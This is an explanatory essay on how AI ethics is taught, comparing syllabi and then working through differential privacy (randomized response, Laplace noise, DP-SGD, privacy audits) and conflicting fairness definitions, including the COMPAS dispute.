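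Those 75 syllabi cover a different mix of topics from the nine technical courses. The most common category, which combines privacy, law and data governance, appears in 42 percent of the syllabi. Accountability and policy appear in 32 percent, ethical frameworks and human-AI interaction in 24 percent each, algorithmic bias and fairness in 18 percent, and safety and robustness in 16 percent. Robustness dominates the technical courses but is near the bottom here. Fairness is not the most common topic in either kind of course, at least in India.

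The American evidence is more favourable to fairness. *How AI Ethics is Taught* (Aljedaani and Parthasarathy, 2026) examined 955 AI-related syllabi from leading US universities and found ethics content in 83, or almost 9 percent. Most of these gave it one or two sessions, and common themes were algorithmic bias, privacy, transparency and social impact. The American share is about four times the Indian one, but the two aren't directly comparable because the Indian study divided by all the computing courses its researchers could find, while the American study divided only by AI-related courses.

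Privacy is prominent in both the ethics syllabi and the technical courses, but they teach different skills, so a student could do well in one and struggle in the other. In the Indian syllabi, privacy includes anonymization, compliance and regulation. At UMass, students run attacks that test whether a given record was in the training data, then implement differential privacy and measure the loss of accuracy.

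Seven of the nine technical courses include fairness, compared with 18 percent of the Indian syllabi with ethics content, but courses of both kinds that cover it usually give it only one session. The most useful question about a syllabus is therefore how many hours fairness gets and whether students do graded work on it. Mittal and colleagues found that none of the 75 courses documented any assessment specific to AI ethics, although general examinations may have included questions on it.

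Broad headings can also hide gaps. *Data Provenance and Ethics in the Curricula of U.S. Health AI Education* (2026) reports that 29 of 36 US programmes on AI in health covered ethics, but only eight covered data provenance, meaning where a dataset came from and what its limits are. Of the 29 programmes that covered ethics, 22 did not cover provenance. In *Mapping Social and Environmental Dimensions in AI Ethics Education*, Hooper (2026) coded the topics of 24 syllabi from 2023 to 2025 and found social effects throughout, but only nine of the 285 coded topics concerned the environment. Her social category combines bias, privacy, security and explainability, so her counts cannot be used to rank them. Hooper also warns that a syllabus may differ from what happened in class, which applies to every count above.

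The problem is older than language models. Slides by Casey Fiesler, who researches technology ethics at the University of Colorado, cite a 2019 study by Jeffrey Saltz and colleagues in which 12 percent of technical classes explicitly mentioned ethics, privacy or similar matters in their descriptions or syllabi. In 2020, *More Than "If Time Allows"*, by Garrett, Beard and Fiesler, compared standalone ethics classes with technical AI courses. Its title refers to the habit of leaving ethics to whatever time remains.

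### Why some subjects lose their weeks

People tend to teach what they research, and there is decent evidence that this explains which topics drop out. Martin Vechev, who taught the ETH course in 2020 and 2021, co-wrote the paper on certifying neural networks that the course recommended as background reading in 2020 and 2022. The course kept its weeks on certification through every revision. The paper's first author, Gagandeep Singh, now teaches the verification course at Illinois, which has no unit on fairness or privacy either. At Cornell, where the fall 2025 course was mostly about attacks, guests taught the one session on fairness and the one on explainability. TU Graz goes furthest and gives each of its six subject lectures to a different specialist, which is how the course comes to include fairness. But none of the ten topics that Graz students presented afterwards was fairness or privacy.

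ETH's instructors had taught fairness for four years before they dropped it, so the arrival of language models explains that change better than the instructors' specialty does. Four of the five new sessions concern language models. The Tokyo course shows the same preference in a new syllabus. Its first four subject classes cover fairness, privacy, security and explainability in discriminative models, which sort inputs into categories. The last two cover privacy and security in language models, with no second class on fairness or explainability. Language models also discriminate against groups of people, so the technology does not force this choice. Instructors seem to find the new material on attacks and leaks most urgent, and it displaces subjects for which they have not built an equivalent lecture.

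Language models explain Penn's omission of fairness less well. Only four of the course's lectures are specific to them, and the instructors could have made room for fairness by giving fewer than eight lectures to uncertainty and explanation. They more likely left it out because they had a coherent idea of the course, which is about whether one can rely on a prediction. Neither Penn nor ETH gave a reason on its course website, so the explanations for both courses are inferred from their timetables.

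ETH's course is evidence against the idea that fairness gets dropped because it is hard to examine. Both fairness lectures in 2024 had exercise sheets with solutions, and ETH tells students that the examination resembles the exercises. ETH gave up those lectures for language models, although its lecture on that subject had no exercise that year. UMass fits the idea better, since fairness questions can end in arguments about values, whereas a robustness attack either works or fails. Its ten practical assignments include federated learning, jailbreaks, backdoors, RLHF and attacks that waste computing power, and none is about fairness. But a subject with one session would rarely get an assignment anyway.

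Prerequisites have the least support as an explanation for which topics drop out. UMass requires earlier classes in machine learning, language processing and security, and Penn requires machine learning and experience with proofs. That background prepares students for attacks and proofs, but it prepares them equally well for fairness, whose basic definitions need little more than conditional probability. USC recommends a similar background and gives fairness three sessions. Teaching background material in the course does take time from every subject. At Penn State, six of the 26 schedule entries cover an overview, the basics of machine learning and generative models before the course reaches any property such as fairness or privacy.

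A subject's place in the term may matter as well. UBC teaches fairness in the last week with a set topic, UMass in week 12, and ETH taught it in the two lectures before the final one. When a class is cancelled or a unit on differential privacy overruns, the topics at the end lose time. Nobody has measured how often this happens. Tokyo and UCLA Extension teach fairness straight after the introduction and still give it one session, so an early place does not guarantee more time.

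The language-model explanation is the most useful one for course designers, because the swap happens during revision, when nobody is looking at the whole term. Each time instructors add a language-model session on one property, they can ask what the matching session would be for the others. In Tokyo's course, that would mean adding a class on fairness in language models after the two on privacy and security. In ETH's, it would have meant keeping one fairness lecture and rewriting its examples.

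## Teaching differential privacy as a proven guarantee

Differential privacy is the part of a privacy unit that rests on a proof. *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2013) describes it as a data holder's promise to each person in the data that taking part will not affect them, whatever other information anyone has. An algorithm can satisfy this promise only approximately, and the number ε (epsilon) measures how closely.

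Earlier methods set rules for what a published table may look like. One of them, k-anonymity, requires every row to match at least k − 1 others on the attributes an outsider might already know, such as age and postcode. Adam Smith's *Privacy in Statistics and Machine Learning Lecture 4* gives two hospital tables that both meet such a rule. Alice, a 28-year-old patient, appears in both. One table narrows her condition to AIDS, heart disease or a viral infection, and the other to AIDS, tuberculosis, flu or cancer. Together, the tables reveal that she has AIDS, the only condition on both lists. Smith concludes that restricting the form of the output is not enough. Differential privacy instead restricts the algorithm that produces the output.

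### The definition

A randomized algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

- **D and D′** are datasets that differ in one person's record. Smith replaces the record with another, while other authors add or remove one. Switching conventions can double ε for the same algorithm, so a course should choose one and keep it.
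- **M** is the whole procedure, including its random choices, and **P** is the probability over those choices alone. The data are fixed, so the proof needs no assumption about where they came from.
- **S** is any set of outputs, such as all the results of a health study that would lead an insurer to refuse this person.
- **ε** is the privacy loss. The constant e is about 2.718, and e^ε is the largest factor by which one record can change the probability of an outcome. At ε = 0.1 the factor is about 1.1. At ε = 0 the output cannot depend on the data at all, which is perfectly private and useless.
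- **δ** (delta) is a small allowance for breaking the limit. When δ = 0, researchers speak of pure differential privacy.

Because D and D′ can swap places, the limit applies in both directions.

### Randomized response, worked in full

Suppose a lecturer asks 1,000 students whether they have ever cheated in an exam. Each student secretly tosses two coins and gives the false answer only if both land heads. Each answer is therefore true with probability 3/4, the same figure as in lecture notes from Boston University.

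A student who has cheated says yes with probability 3/4, and one who hasn't says yes with probability 1/4, so the ratio is 3. The ratio for a "no" is also 3, in the other direction. The other students' coin flips don't depend on this student's record, so their probabilities cancel in the ratio. Any list of 1,000 answers is therefore at most three times as likely under one version of the record as under the other. Summing over the lists in any set S gives the same limit for S. Hence e^ε = 3, which proves differential privacy with ε = ln 3 (about 1.1) and δ = 0.

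The lecturer can still estimate what share of students cheated. If the true share is p, the expected share of "yes" answers is 3p/4 + (1 − p)/4 = 1/4 + p/2. If 40 percent say yes, the estimate is p = 2 × (0.40 − 0.25) = 30 percent. The coin flips alone give this estimate a standard error of 2.7 percentage points, which rises to 3.1 if the students are a random sample of a larger population. Truthful answers from the same sample would give a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the privacy protection roughly doubles the error.

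The ratio also limits what anyone can learn about one student. Suppose a classmate thinks there is a 10 percent chance that Ben cheated, which is odds of 1 to 9. A "yes" from Ben multiplies the odds by 3, to 3 to 9, or 25 percent. A "no" lowers the chance to just under 4 percent. However much the classmate already knows about Ben, that knowledge is included in the 10 percent, and the answer can't multiply the odds by more than 3.

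If the lecturer asks the same question ten times and the students toss fresh coins each time, the privacy losses add up, which is called composition. ε rises to about 11 and the largest ratio to 3^10 = 59,049. Ten "yes" answers would raise the classmate's belief that Ben cheated from 10 percent to above 99.9 percent. A cheater gives ten in a row only about 6 percent of the time, but eight "yes" answers and two "no" answers are common for a cheater and still multiply the odds by 3^6 = 729. That raises the belief to about 99 percent, so the inequality no longer protects Ben even though it still holds.

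If Ben tossed the coins once and repeated that answer ten times, the loss would stay at 1.1. Copying an answer is post-processing, a computation on the output alone, and by the data-processing inequality post-processing cannot weaken the guarantee. Students who can explain why the two surveys differ understand composition.

### The Laplace mechanism and the price of privacy

Randomized response suits people who don't trust the lecturer. If they do, the lecturer can collect true answers and add noise once, to the total:

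1. Choose the quantity f to publish, such as the number of students who cheated.
2. Find its sensitivity Δ, the most that f can change when one record changes. For a count, Δ = 1. For the average of n numbers between 0 and R, Δ = R/n.
3. Draw a random number from the Laplace distribution with scale Δ/ε, whose density at y is proportional to exp(−ε|y|/Δ). It has a sharp peak at zero and symmetrical tails.
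4. Publish f plus that number.

The proof fits on one line of a blackboard. For any output t, the ratio of its densities under D and D′ is exp(ε(|t − f(D′)| − |t − f(D)|)/Δ). By the triangle inequality, the difference between the two distances is at most |f(D) − f(D′)|, which is at most Δ, so the ratio is at most e^ε.

Dwork and Roth describe an attack that shows why differential privacy adds noise. Someone asks a medical database how many people have the sickle cell trait, then how many people not named X have it. Subtracting one exact answer from the other reveals X's status, even though each question covers a large group. If Laplace noise with ε = 1.1 is added to each answer, the difference has a standard deviation of about 1.8 people, which hides a difference of one.

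The table shows the privacy protection and the error at each level of ε. The errors are the standard errors, in percentage points, that the noise alone causes in the estimated share of cheaters among 1,000 students.

| ε | Largest ratio, e^ε | Highest belief after one answer, from 10% | Error, randomized response | Error, Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 11% | 32 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 15% | 6.3 | 0.28 |
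| 1.1 | 3 | 25% | 2.7 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 45% | 1.3 | 0.07 |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.7% | 0.06 | 0.02 |

At ε = 1.1, the Laplace count is about 21 times more accurate than randomized response with coins, because the lecturer adds noise once instead of 1,000 times. This advantage grows with class size, because four times as many students would halve the error of randomized response but quarter that of the Laplace estimate.

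### Private training by clipping and noise

The same idea protects the data that train a neural network. Ordinary training repeatedly takes a batch of examples, computes the gradient and adjusts the model. The private version is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD:

1. Pick a random batch, including each example with a small fixed probability.
2. Compute a separate gradient for each example in the batch.
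3. Clip each gradient. If its length exceeds a limit C, shrink it to length C. With C = 1, the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8).
4. Add the clipped gradients together, then add noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation C × σ to every coordinate. The number σ is the noise multiplier.
5. Divide by the expected batch size and update the model.
6. Repeat, while a program known as a privacy accountant keeps track of the total ε.

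Clipping ensures that one example can change the sum by at most C, so C serves the same purpose as Δ did for the count. Random batches also strengthen the guarantee because most steps don't use a given example. The noise is normal rather than Laplace because normal noise scales with a gradient's ordinary length, while Laplace noise scales with the sum of its absolute values, which is far larger when there are millions of coordinates. Normal noise requires a δ above zero. Because post-processing can't weaken the guarantee, the finished model can answer any number of questions with no further privacy loss for the people in its training data.

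UMass Amherst tells students to set δ = 1/N, where N is the number of training examples. This value is too large, because an algorithm that publishes one randomly chosen person's entire record satisfies differential privacy with ε = 0 and δ = 1/N. The students' own datasets need only 100 examples, so δ could be as large as one percent. A value well below 1/N, such as 1/N², avoids the problem.

The loss of accuracy is partly unavoidable. Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, prove that for one pass through shuffled data in M updates, either the noise multiplier σ is at least 1/√(2 ln M) or an attacker gains a substantial advantage. For 1,000 updates the threshold is about 0.27. Below it, their bound implies that the attacker can tell D from D′ with both error rates at or under 28 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.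 They also found that noise at the threshold already reduced accuracy considerably in realistic training. They attribute the limit to the standard definition's assumption that the attacker sees every noisy update, not to the algorithm, so an attacker who sees only the finished model may be much less successful.

### What it cost a language model

A clear recent example is VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model that Google trained from scratch with DP-SGD. In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) report a guarantee of ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words). Training took 100,000 updates, with about 518,000 sequences in each batch and a noise multiplier of 0.61. Such large batches dilute the noise but require more computation, which is one reason private training is so expensive.

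The table gives the percentage of correct answers on three standard tests.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B, private | Gemma 3 1B, not private | GPT-2 1.5B, not private |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E, school science questions | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag, choosing how a passage continues | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA, factual questions | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and colleagues describe VaultGemma as about as useful as non-private models from roughly five years earlier. That is a little generous, because GPT-2, released in 2019, still beats VaultGemma by almost nine points on HellaSwag. But part of its gap to Gemma 3 comes from using Gemma 2's older training recipe rather than from privacy. To measure the privacy benefit, the team prompted each model with 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and checked whether it produced the next 50. Every non-private Gemma model reproduced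 some of its training text, but the team detected none from VaultGemma.

Test scores may not capture everything a model loses through private training. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) asked models to write encyclopedia articles and used another language model to check each claim against the real article. On science topics, 39.5 percent of claims by the privately trained VaultGemma were correct, compared with 50.4 percent for Gemma 3. GPT-2 scored 39.1 percent even though its training data predate the articles. The exact margins are uncertain because human annotators often disagreed with the automatic checker about whether an article supported a claim. In a smaller experiment judged by people, a privately trained model also made more false claims.

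Ramesh and colleagues also taught GPT-2 invented facts, with only five facts at each level of repetition. When trained without differential privacy, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass over 15 passes through the data. At ε of 13 or less, it learned none, even those that appeared 60 times per pass. A test this small probably exaggerates the effect for a large corpus, but it shows students that noise strong enough to hide one person's record can also hide things the developer wants the model to learn.

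### What the guarantee does not promise

The guarantee does not stop anyone from drawing conclusions about a person from facts about the population. Dwork (2011) illustrates this with a smoker named Mary. A study finds that smoking causes cancer, and her insurance premiums go up. They would have gone up whether or not her data were in the study, so the increase does not count as a privacy loss under differential privacy. She may also benefit if the finding persuades her to stop smoking. Students often need time with this example because the higher premiums do harm Mary, but the definition covers only harm that comes from her taking part.

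When ε is large, a differential privacy guarantee can be true but almost meaningless. The University of Washington's *Lecture 26 differential privacy* warns that practical systems have used budgets of 2, 4 or 8 for each feature of an application, which add up quickly. Two features with budgets of 8 have a combined ε of 16, which allows an output to be up to e^16, or almost nine million, times more likely with one person's data than without it. This doesn't show that the data have leaked, but the proof no longer rules it out, so any remaining confidence has to come from experiments.

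The guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. VaultGemma's guarantee covers a single sequence, not a person or a document. The training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, and Sinha and colleagues count repeated sequences as separate units. Adding ε = 2 for each of seven copies of a sequence gives ε = 14, so a person whose details appear in many places has a much weaker guarantee than ε = 2.

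Data outside the private training step get no protection. If a developer applies DP-SGD only when fine-tuning a model, whatever the model memorized earlier remains, and Sinha and colleagues warn of a "false sense of security". Prompts given to the trained model are also unprotected. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) reports an experiment with GPT-2 fine-tuned at ε = 2, 4 and 8. At every ε, the researchers correctly matched the network's internal values to the prompts that produced them for all 1,500 new prompts tested.

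### How people misread it

Boston University and UMass Amherst publish their assignments on differential privacy but no record of what students get wrong. Professionals' errors in code and published claims are much better documented. They are only indirect evidence about beginners, but they point to the steps that need the most practice.

Sensitivity is the most common source of error. Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, audited 12 open-source libraries and found 13 violations of the stated guarantees. They argue that most violations come from how programmers connect the pieces, not from the noise-adding routines. Typical errors are underestimating sensitivity, scaling the noise incorrectly, adding up privacy losses incorrectly, and letting the raw data influence a step that the proof treats as independent of the data. For example, a programmer who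 clips ages to the oldest age in the dataset has used one person's record without counting the privacy loss.

People also run a different algorithm from the one they proved private. Ertan and van Dijk point out that most implementations of DP-SGD shuffle the data into fixed batches but report an ε that assumes independent random sampling. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) describes a smaller mismatch in recent versions of a popular library, where dividing by a different batch size can make the guarantee weaker than the standard analysis implies.

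Smith warns against a more basic error, calling a table or plot differentially private. Only the process that produced it can have that property. Students who will have to judge other people's claims can use *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), the official NIST guidance, which comes with Python notebooks.

### Audits that can refute a claimed ε

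Because the definition covers every set of outputs, it also limits every attack. Suppose an attacker looks at a trained model and guesses whether one particular example was in the training data. Let S be the set of models for which the attacker says yes. Then P(M(D) ∈ S) is the attack's true positive rate (TPR), P(M(D′) ∈ S) is its false positive rate (FPR), and the definition becomes

TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

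An auditor turns this around. Anyone who measures the two rates knows that ε is at least ln((TPR − δ)/FPR), apart from sampling error.

Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging Differential Privacy*, used this to refute a published result. The system recognized handwritten digits with 98.9 percent accuracy at a claimed ε of 0.21, about 30 times lower than the previous best. They took one digit, gave it a wrong label and drew a small checkerboard in the corner. They trained 100,000 models with that image and 100,000 without it, and guessed "with" whenever a model's error on the image was low. They got 174 false positives and 4,922 true positives, when an ε of 0.21 would allow only about 216 true positives. After allowing generously for chance, they concluded ε was above 2.79.

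The cause was a familiar mistake about sensitivity. The code divided by the batch size once too often, which made the noise 4,096 times too small. The developers accepted the finding and began increasing the noise. Tramèr and colleagues say that 1,000 models, or about eight hours on one graphics processor, would have been enough to reject the claim with 99 percent confidence.

Newer methods require training fewer models. In *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (2023), the auditor trains a single model, randomly including or leaving out each of many test examples, and then guesses which ones were included. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) audits a model after its release by comparing known training data with other data. The two sets may differ in other ways, as patient groups can in an observational medical study, so the method has to correct for those differences.

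### What makes it teachable

Differential privacy takes little time to teach because it has one definition, which a survey, a count and a neural network can all satisfy, whereas a teacher of alignment has to start by choosing among definitions. Boston University spends three meetings on the basics, algorithms and private model training, right after one on attacks, and students read from the first three chapters of Dwork and Roth. Carnegie Mellon's privacy course, *10-799* (2024), covers differential privacy in one lecture with a coding exercise, then has students simulate attacks and defences in class. OpenDP's *cs208 annotated bibliography* lists a primer by Wood and colleagues for non-technical readers and a book by Near and Abuah for programmers, which helps when a class includes both.

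The main proofs are short enough for students to reproduce in an exam. The proof for randomized response takes about a page in Dwork and Roth. The accounting proof for DP-SGD is too long for this, so in a combined course it is better to state the theorem and use software to compute ε.

Students can also plot how much accuracy a model loses as its privacy guarantee gets stronger. The UMass assignment has them train with two clipping limits and three noise multipliers, report ε for each of the six runs and compare the results with a model trained without privacy. They can then repeat their earlier membership attack on the best private model. Students can't determine an acceptable ε from the plot alone, because that depends on whose data the model uses and what a leak would do to those people. They also need to plot each group separately to see how the loss of accuracy differs between groups.

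Composition makes good exam questions because students can work out by hand what a second survey does to the first one's guarantee. Audits let students test a privacy claim themselves, and the survey example is simple enough for everyone to try. A teacher can hand out a program that claims ε = 1.1 but gives the wrong answer with probability 1/10, when the claim requires 1/4. Students run it 10,000 times on a true "yes" and 10,000 times on a true "no", and see about 9,000 and 1,000 "yes" answers. Given 1,000 in the second case, the claim allows at most about 3,000 in the first, so it is false. If the teacher changes the probability of a wrong answer to 0.249, the claim is still false, but the same test will usually miss it.

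## Teaching fairness when the definitions conflict

A fairness unit needs at least four definitions, while a privacy unit can rest on one. Each fairness definition expresses a reasonable moral idea, but a model that makes mistakes can rarely satisfy all of them. Students can prove this with fractions in a single class. Choosing which definition to give up requires arguments about people and institutions, so the unit also needs time for those.

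### Four definitions

Let Y be a person's true outcome, where Y = 1 means, for example, that the person would repay a loan. Let Ŷ be the model's yes-or-no decision, G the person's group, and R the model's score if it produces one.

Demographic parity requires the model to say yes equally often in each group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = 2)

Demographic parity rests on the moral idea that both groups have an equal claim to what the model hands out. It suits university admissions or hiring, where a law or policy may call for proportional shares. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) raise two objections in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. A lender could choose borrowers carefully in one group and carelessly in the other and still satisfy the criterion. A model that predicted repayment perfectly would fail it whenever the groups' repayment rates differed.

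Equalized odds, which Hardt and his co-authors propose instead, requires equal error rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = 2), for y = 0 and y = 1

When y = 0, the formula compares false positive rates. When y = 1, it compares the share of true cases that the model recognizes, which is one minus the miss rate. The moral idea is that people with the same outcome should face the same risk of a mistake. A weaker version, equal opportunity, requires only the y = 1 condition. In lending, this means that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in both groups.

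Calibration requires a score to mean the same thing in each group:

P(Y = 1 | R = r, G = 1) = P(Y = 1 | R = r, G = 2), for every score r

Calibration requires that if 30 percent of the people with a certain score in one group default, 30 percent of the people with that score in the other group should too. Equal precision applies the same condition to a yes-or-no prediction, replacing R = r with Ŷ = 1. Students tend to treat the two as one, but Chouldechova (2017) points out in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that a calibrated score can have unequal precision. Suppose everyone above the cut-off scores 0.9 in one group and 0.6 in the other. If the score is calibrated for both groups, precision is 90 percent in the first and 60 percent in the second.

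Individual fairness compares people instead of groups:

D(M(x), M(x′)) ≤ d(x, x′)

Under this definition, fairness means treating like cases alike. It requires D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y), where M(x) gives the model's probability of each outcome for person x, D measures the distance between two people's probabilities, and d is how much the two people differ for the task at hand. If d = 0.05, their chances of a loan may differ by at most five percentage points. A sharp cut-off therefore fails, because two almost identical applicants can fall on opposite sides of it.

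In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) call finding the distance measure d one of the most challenging parts of their framework. They expect a regulator or a civil rights organization to propose a public measure that people can dispute. They also show that differential privacy is a special case of their fairness condition. If x and x′ are databases and d is ε times the number of records that appear in only one of them, the inequality is the privacy guarantee. Students who have just finished the privacy unit can check this.

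Many students will first suggest deleting the group column from the data. Hardt and colleagues explain that this fails because other features, such as the languages a family speaks at home, can reveal the group.

### The impossibility result by hand

Suppose a court uses a tool that flags defendants as likely to be rearrested. Each of two groups has 1,000 defendants, and the police will rearrest 500 in Group 1 and 200 in Group 2. In both groups, 80 percent of the people the tool flags will be rearrested (its precision), and it fails to flag 20 percent of those who will be rearrested (its miss rate).

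1. In Group 1 the tool correctly flags 80 percent of the 500, or 400 people. Those are 80 percent of its flags, so it flags 500 people and is wrong about 100. The other 500 people stay out of trouble, so the false positive rate is 100/500, or 20 percent.
2. In Group 2 it correctly flags 160 people out of 200. It therefore flags 200 in total and is wrong about 40. Here 800 people stay out of trouble, so the false positive rate is 40/800, or 5 percent.

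A law-abiding person in Group 1 is four times as likely to be flagged as one in Group 2. The groups differ only in their base rate, the share of people the police rearrest, which is 50 percent in Group 1 and 20 percent in Group 2.

To get the general rule, students replace the numbers with letters. Let p be the base rate, PPV the precision, FNR the miss rate and N the size of the group. The tool makes p(1 − FNR)N correct flags. For each correct flag it makes (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the (1 − p)N people who stay out of trouble gives Chouldechova's identity:

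FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If a tool has the same positive predictive value (PPV) and false negative rate (FNR) in two groups but the base rate p differs between them, its false positive rates must also differ, unless its flags are always right or always wrong.

Students learn more if they then try to repair the example. The table shows the three ways to equalize two of the quantities. Each cell lists Group 1's figure, then Group 2's.

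| Quantities the court equalizes | Precision | Miss rate | False positive rate | Wrong flags in total | Missed rearrests in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision and miss rate | 80%, 80% | 20%, 20% | 20%, 5% | 140 | 140 |
| Miss rate and false positive rate | 80%, 50% | 20%, 20% | 20%, 20% | 260 | 140 |
| Precision and false positive rate | 80%, 80% | 80%, 20% | 5%, 5% | 65 | 440 |

The court can produce the results in both lower rows without a new model. To equalize the error rates, it leaves Group 1's flags unchanged and makes the tool worse for Group 2, by cancelling 4 percent of that group's flags at random and flagging 16 percent of its unflagged members. To equalize precision and false positives, it cancels three out of four of Group 1's flags at random. A better tool could improve these figures, but the conflict would remain as long as the tool flagged some people wrongly.

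### The COMPAS dispute

In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, was biased against black defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS labelled black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Among those who did reoffend, it labelled black defendants low risk about half as often. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that the tool's precision was the same for both races, and other critics of ProPublica showed that the scores were well calibrated.

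Chouldechova reanalysed ProPublica's data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and found that both sides had their statistics right. The recorded rate of reoffending was 51 percent for black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants. With equal precision and equal miss rates, the identity gives black defendants a false positive rate about 1.6 times that of white defendants. The real gap was wider, partly because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of black reoffenders than of white ones. Chouldechova also found a large gap at the higher cut-off for "high risk" that some critics of ProPublica preferred.

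Her article also converts error rates into jail time. If a flag adds 60 days in jail, the average law-abiding person in the worked example serves 12 extra days in Group 1 and 3 in Group 2. The gap equals the extra penalty multiplied by the difference in false positive rates.

In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) prove that three fairness conditions can all hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction. The conditions are that scores are calibrated within each group, that people who have the trait being predicted get the same average score in both groups, and that people who lack it also get the same average score in both groups. The 2016 version of a related paper, *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, appeared a month later, in October.

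A short argument with averages is enough for an exam. Let u be the average score of people who have the trait and v the average score of those who lack it. Suppose u and v are each the same in both groups. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate p, so p = pu + (1 − p)v. Rearranged, this is p(1 − u) = (1 − p)v. If u is below 1, then p/(1 − p) = v/(1 − u). The right side is the same for both groups, so their base rates are equal. If u = 1, then v = 0 and the scores are perfect.

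Kleinberg and colleagues also prove an approximate version. If the three conditions nearly hold, then either the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect, so relaxing the conditions slightly does not remove the conflict. The theorem applies to any way of assigning scores, including a judge's own estimates, so students should know that replacing the computer with a person does not remove the conflict either.

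### Three places to intervene

A developer who has chosen a definition of fairness can change the data, the training or the threshold, the score above which the model predicts yes. One hiring example can illustrate all three. Suppose a company has records of 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and its managers rated 500 of the men and 200 of the women as good employees.

- **Data.** Before training, the company gives each record a weight: 0.7 for men with good ratings, 1.3 for other men, 1.75 for women with good ratings and about 0.81 for other women. The weighted share of good ratings is then 35 percent for both sexes. This makes sense if the managers underrated women. If the ratings were accurate, the model learns from a distorted picture. The weights also guarantee nothing about the trained model's decisions, so the company still has to measure them.
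- **Training.** The company adds a fairness constraint, as in courses organized around optimization. For example, the shares of good men and good women whom the model recommends may differ by at most five points. This can give the best accuracy for a given level of fairness, but it requires the original data and training code, which a company that buys its model won't have.
- **Threshold.** Suppose the company invites everyone who scores above 60, which reaches 400 of the 500 good men but only 120 of the 200 good women. Lowering the women's cut-off to 50 reaches 160, so both shares are 80 percent and the result satisfies equal opportunity. This needs only the scores, the groups and the outcomes. Hardt and colleagues prove that if the scores are the best possible predictions, then the best model that satisfies equal opportunity can be built from them in this way.

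Equalized odds is harder to reach with thresholds. It may require choosing randomly between two thresholds within a group, and the result can be no better than the tool's performance on the group it serves worst. Hardt and colleagues see this as an incentive to collect better data on that group.

The threshold method is the easiest to code, but its unequal treatment of people is the most obvious. A woman who scores 55 gets an interview, while a man with the same score does not. The US Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cut-offs by sex or race on employment-related tests, and that ban probably covers this score. Students who have only practised coding the method might recommend something illegal.

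### What students can prove and what they must argue

The identity, the theorem about averages, and the proof that a perfect predictor satisfies equalized odds are all suitable for exams. Students can also prove that a model is calibrated if it scores everyone at their group's base rate, even though it doesn't distinguish between people in the same group. This exercise shows why calibration alone isn't sufficient.

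Proofs can also show the limits of statistical tests for fairness. Hardt and colleagues construct two cases. In one, the most accurate score combines a relevant record, such as financial history, with the person's group or a proxy for it. In the other, it uses only wealth, which differs between the groups and directly predicts repayment. Many people would call the first score profiling but be less sure about the second. Yet the outcomes, groups and scores have the same joint distribution in both cases, so no test on those data alone can distinguish them, and students have to ask what causes what. Boston University's *Responsible AI* (2025) spends the last two of its seven fairness classes on causality and on counterfactual fairness, which concerns what the model would have decided had the person belonged to another group.

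Counting errors does not settle the choice either. In the court example, the top row, with equal precision and miss rates, has 280 errors, compared with 400 and 505 for the other two. Chouldechova cites estimates that a missed reoffender is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as bad as a wrong flag, and at all those ratios the top row still does the least total harm. If a wrong flag is more than four times as bad as a miss, flagging nobody does the least harm. The case for equal error rates therefore has to depend on who bears the errors. In the top row, 100 of the 140 wrong flags fall on Group 1. But equalizing the error rates as in the second row adds 120 wrong flags in Group 2 and helps nobody in Group 1. Students who favour equal error rates should have to answer this strong objection.

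Students should also question the data, because arrest is only a stand-in for crime. Suppose 500 people in each group reoffend, but the police arrest all 500 in Group 1 and only 200 in Group 2. The true base rates are then equal, and the conflict between the definitions comes from the labels. A student might reasonably conclude that the court should not use the tool.

The mathematical results show that the court has to choose a definition of fairness, but not which one it should choose. Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly decline to recommend one, and Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". Courses may spend too little time on the arguments for choosing one definition over another. *A Justice Lens on Fairness and Ethics Courses in Computing Education* (Andrews, Kanubala and colleagues, 2025) examined 24 syllabi from US institutions. At the predominantly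 white institutions, which made up most of the sample, discussions of fairness mostly concerned definitions, measures and ways to reduce bias, and justice was the least explored theme.

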